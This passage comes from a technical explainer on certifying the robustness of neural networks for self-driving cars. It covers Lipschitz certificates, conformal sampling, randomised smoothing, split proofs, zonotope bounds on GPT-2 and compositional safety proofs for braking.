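An ℓ2 radius limits the total change to an image, so the change it allows per pixel depends on the image size. Hu and colleagues do not give their image size, but 224 × 224 pixels in three colours is usual for ImageNet. If a total change of 36/255 is spread evenly over those 150,528 values, each value changes by 36/√150,528, or about 0.09, of one brightness step out of 255. Even at 64 × 64 pixels, each value would change by only about a third of a step. A radius of 1 on the larger image allows about two thirds of a step per value.

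The change can be concentrated in a few colour values. With a radius of 36/255, one value could change by 36 steps, or 36 values by six steps each. But even a radius of 1 does not cover a single pixel changing from black to white, a distance of √3, or about 1.7.

Local robustness to a change of one brightness step in every value would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 on a 224 × 224 image and 9.8 on a 1920 × 1080 frame. The required radius grows with resolution, but the available margins may grow too. Doubling an image's width and height by replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies doubles the ℓ2 distance between any two images, so the margins could be twice as large. It is not known whether training would produce such margins on real camera images.

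The certificate also has an advantage over proofs that a verifier computes in advance. It takes one run, so a car could compute it for every frame and slow down or rely more on radar when the radius is small.

Like other robustness proofs, the certificate does not show that the answer is right. It also depends on the estimate of L, and a common estimation method approaches the true value from below. If the estimate were 5% too low in each of 32 layers, the certified radius would be about five times too large. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier in which researchers found exploitable errors. It certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, even though adversarial examples existed within the stated radius.

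LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and an approximate update formula, so its matrices can drift slightly from orthogonal. Hu and colleagues make them orthogonal again after each pass through the training data. A carmaker could also compute an upper limit on each finished matrix's Lipschitz constant and reduce the certified radius accordingly.

### Lipschitz networks for driving

Certifiable networks can do more than classify images. Brau and colleagues cite Massena and colleagues' work on segmenting medical images, as well as text classifiers whose certificates give the number of edits that cannot change the answer. In slides on segmentation from the Toulouse research institute ANITI (2026), the practical question is how far the share of correctly labelled pixels can fall when noise has an ℓ2 size of 0.25.

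If L = 1 for the full list of scores over all pixels, we can bound how many pixel labels the noise can change. Changing the label of a pixel with margin m uses up at least m²/2 of the squared noise size. For noise of size 0.25, the squared size is 0.0625. If every margin is 0.05, each changed label uses at least 0.00125 of that, so at most 50 pixels can change. This bound is more useful than a yes-or-no answer for the whole image, because a few wrong pixels along a kerb rarely matter.

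None of the applications in the survey is a driving task. A carmaker would also have to replace its network to use the method, which could mean giving up attention, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Openpilot's policy network uses attention. Researchers have built modified versions of attention with a finite constant, but according to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet achieved certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

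Weather is a deeper problem. The steering experiment by Ghalan and colleagues used 84 × 28 colour images, each made up of 7,056 values. If fog changes every value by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance between the clear and foggy images is 0.2 × √7,056 = 16.8. To guarantee that the steering changes by less than the experiment's limit of 0.84 degrees, L would have to be below 0.05 degrees per unit of distance. The same limit would then apply to every other pair of images that far apart, including a straight road and a bend, so the network could hardly steer.

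One option is to use Lipschitz certificates only for small sensor errors and a different method for weather. Another is to change the distance measure so that fog counts as a small change and a bend in the road as a large one. The theorem allows this because its derivation does not depend on the ℓ2 norm, but researchers would first have to find a suitable measure for road scenes.

### Guarantees from random samples

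Sampling leaves the network unchanged but weakens the guarantee. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses conformal inference, which works by ranking samples.

In the simplest version, researchers draw random images from the allowed set, run the network on each and record how far the output strays from the average. Suppose they draw 8,000 images and use the second-largest deviation as a threshold. If more than 0.1% of the allowed images exceeded that threshold, the sample would contain at least eight of them on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 0.3%. The researchers can therefore be 99.7% confident that at least 99.9% of the allowed images stay within the threshold.

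The threshold gives a range for every class score at every pixel. A pixel counts as robust if the bottom of the range for its original class is above the top of the range for every other class.

Ranges of this kind are too wide when a network has millions of outputs. Hashemi and colleagues narrowed them by training a small network to imitate the large one. They bounded the small network with an ordinary verifier and used ranking only for the difference between the two. This worked when only a few pixels could vary.

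*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, a follow-up on the same networks, drops the imitation and instead compares each output with the nearest mixture of outputs sampled earlier, so the whole image can vary. The confidence is 99.7% in all four of its cases.

| Images | Parameters | Input in pixels | Share of samples covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 grey | 99.9% | 9.8 minutes |
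| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 grey | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
| Road scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 960 × 720 colour | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 2048 × 1024 colour | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

The Cityscapes network has about twice as many parameters as openpilot's standard model and takes 6.3 million input values, slightly more than a 1920 × 1080 colour frame. On a machine with 48 GB of graphics memory, α,β-CROWN and NNV both ran out of memory on the three smaller networks.

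Sampling only requires running the network, so it would work on a production network of any size. A carmaker could run the 8-bit version on the car's chip, and the result would include the effects of rounding, which most proofs leave out.

### What the samples leave out

The guarantee covers images drawn from a particular distribution, where the worst images may be extremely rare. In the Cityscapes test, every image within an ℓ2 radius of up to 0.82 was equally likely. In almost all of these images, the change is spread over all 6.3 million values, so a typical value changes by less than a tenth of a brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

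An attacker would concentrate the change on the image values that most affect the score. If the score responds in proportion to the change, the worst image within the radius moves it about 2,500 times as far as a typical random one. The test left fewer than 0.08% of pixels undecided, which is unsurprising for noise this weak.

The follow-up also tried a stronger disturbance, darkening about 41,000 bright pixels in a CamVid image. In a check with a million new samples, only about three fell outside the computed ranges, although the guarantee allowed 1,000. The method was therefore conservative for the distribution it sampled, but we can't infer anything from the check about images that random darkening almost never produces.

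Defenders can answer that weather does not search for inputs that make a network fail, as an attacker would. If the samples came from measured strengths of fog, rain and glare, a statement about 99.9% of them would be much closer to what a safety engineer wants than a proof about invisible pixel changes. The result would depend on how well the sampled distribution matched conditions on the road. The follow-up mentions a more cautious form of conformal inference that allows for some mismatch, but leaves it to future work.

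Bounding the rate of very rare failures requires very large samples. With the same ranking rule, a bound of one failure in 100 million would take about 800 million runs, or nearly six years at the speed of the Cityscapes test. The runs are independent, so a thousand machines could finish in about two days. But the result would cover disturbances of only one original image.

Randomised smoothing uses samples to cover every image within a radius, including the worst. It adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two leading classes get shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the certified ℓ2 radius is

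(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.32. The statistical uncertainty is only in the estimated shares.

The vote can use an existing network, but the guarantee applies only to the combined result of many runs, not to a single run. According to Hu and colleagues, certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs. At 10,000 runs per image and openpilot's 20 images a second, the car would have to run its network 200,000 times a second. On Cityscapes, two smoothing methods left between 5% and 39% of pixels without a certificate. Conformal inference left far fewer at the same radii, but its guarantee does not cover the worst case.

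Both methods check whether the labels stay the same, not whether they are correct. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* also treats the segmentation network as a black box, but it uses conformal calibration to control the network's prediction errors. An error rate is easier to use in a safety argument than a perturbation radius. But conformal guarantees normally require new images to resemble the calibration images, so a rate calibrated in summer could be wrong in snow.

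### Splitting a proof

Researchers who want a guarantee for every input can try verifying the network in parts. They prove that every allowed image produces intermediate values in some set A, and then that every point in A produces an acceptable output. In this form of assume-guarantee reasoning, each proof needs only part of the network in memory, and the network does not change.

The choice of A determines whether this works. If we cut the earlier toy network at p and q, and A specifies only that each lies between −4 and 4, the proof of y > −5 fails, as it did with interval bounds. The proof succeeds if A also specifies that p + q = 0. A real network has millions of intermediate values at a cut, and a description of A that kept all their relationships would be as complicated as the layers it replaced.

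If the early layers are too large to verify, developers can leave out the half of the proof that covers them and have the car check on every run whether the intermediate values lie in A. This approach resembles the partial verification of Audi's waypoint network and places no limit on the size of the early layers. But if those layers miss a pedestrian, their values may look just like those for an empty road. The check would then pass and the car would drive on, even though the rest of the proof still held.

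Splitting also does little for a single large layer. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) address the memory limit by adapting the α,β-CROWN software to spread weights and bound coefficients over several graphics cards, using methods borrowed from training large models. The 21 GB of bounds in the eight-camera example would fit easily on a few cards. But extra memory doesn't tighten a given bound, so a property that can't be verified because its bounds are loose would still need more splitting.

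### Compact bounds for a language model

A zonotope is similar to the star sets that NNV uses, but more compact. It describes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that when a verifier passes a zonotope through a network, linear layers transform it exactly, and the verifier replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line plus an interval for the error.

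In the toy network, write x₁ = 2β₁ and x₂ = 2β₂. Then p = 2β₁ + 2β₂ and q = −2β₁ − 2β₂, so the zonotope records that they cancel. For an input between −4 and 4, the ReLU equals half its input plus something between 0 and 2. Introducing one new unknown for each error gives

a = p/2 + 1 + β₃ and b = q/2 + 1 + β₄.

The output y = −a − b = −2 − β₃ − β₄ is at least −4, which proves y > −5 without any split. But as with other linear bounds, the errors build up in a deep network, so verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete.

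*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 transformer blocks. The method checks whether the model's choice of the next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change slightly. GPT-2 scores 50,257 possible tokens, and tracking how every score depends on the input would take too much computation, so the method builds its zonotope for a limited number of them. The tests used 50 samples at each radius.

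GPT-2 has nearly four times as many parameters as openpilot's standard model, and more than 1,600 times as many as the larger vision transformer in VNN-COMP. The work suggests that attention does not rule out certificates for large networks. It isn't evidence about cameras, because a short text gives the model far fewer input numbers than an image does. Ten tokens come to 7,680 numbers in GPT-2, about as many as a 50 × 50 colour picture. The property would also matter little to a safety engineer, since a small change in those numbers usually matches no actual text.

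### From the network to the car

Assume-guarantee reasoning can connect a property of the network to what the vehicle does, which is what engineers care about. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from a safety property of the whole system and derives what the network must satisfy. A neural-network verifier checks that the network meets this requirement. A theorem prover, software for writing and checking mathematical proofs, then shows that the system is safe with any network that meets it.

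A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. If the network never overestimates the distance to an obstacle by more than 2 metres, a controller that brakes at an estimated 18 metres will stop the car in time, ignoring reaction time. A safety engineer could readily use that 2-metre limit as the requirement for the network.

This arrangement also reduces the work after an update. The braking proof holds for any network that meets the requirement, so a new set of weights needs only a new proof that the network meets it. That would matter to a company like Tesla, which replaces its driving network several times a year. But the paper cites only one earlier attempt to verify such systems this way, and that attempt did not connect the two proofs in one system.

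The components must also interpret the values they exchange in the same way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that guarantees for individual components are not enough if the meaning of a value changes at the interface between them. If the network reports the distance to the centre of the car ahead, but the controller treats it as the distance to the rear bumper, the controller will overestimate the distance to a 4.5-metre car's bumper by 2.25 metres. That error exceeds the whole allowance, even if both proofs are correct.

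The requirement is still hard to state in terms of pixels, because "no overestimate above 2 metres" has to hold for every image of an obstacle at a given distance. A generator could supply the images, as in VNN-COMP's distance-estimation benchmark, but the braking guarantee would then have the same limits as that benchmark's proofs.
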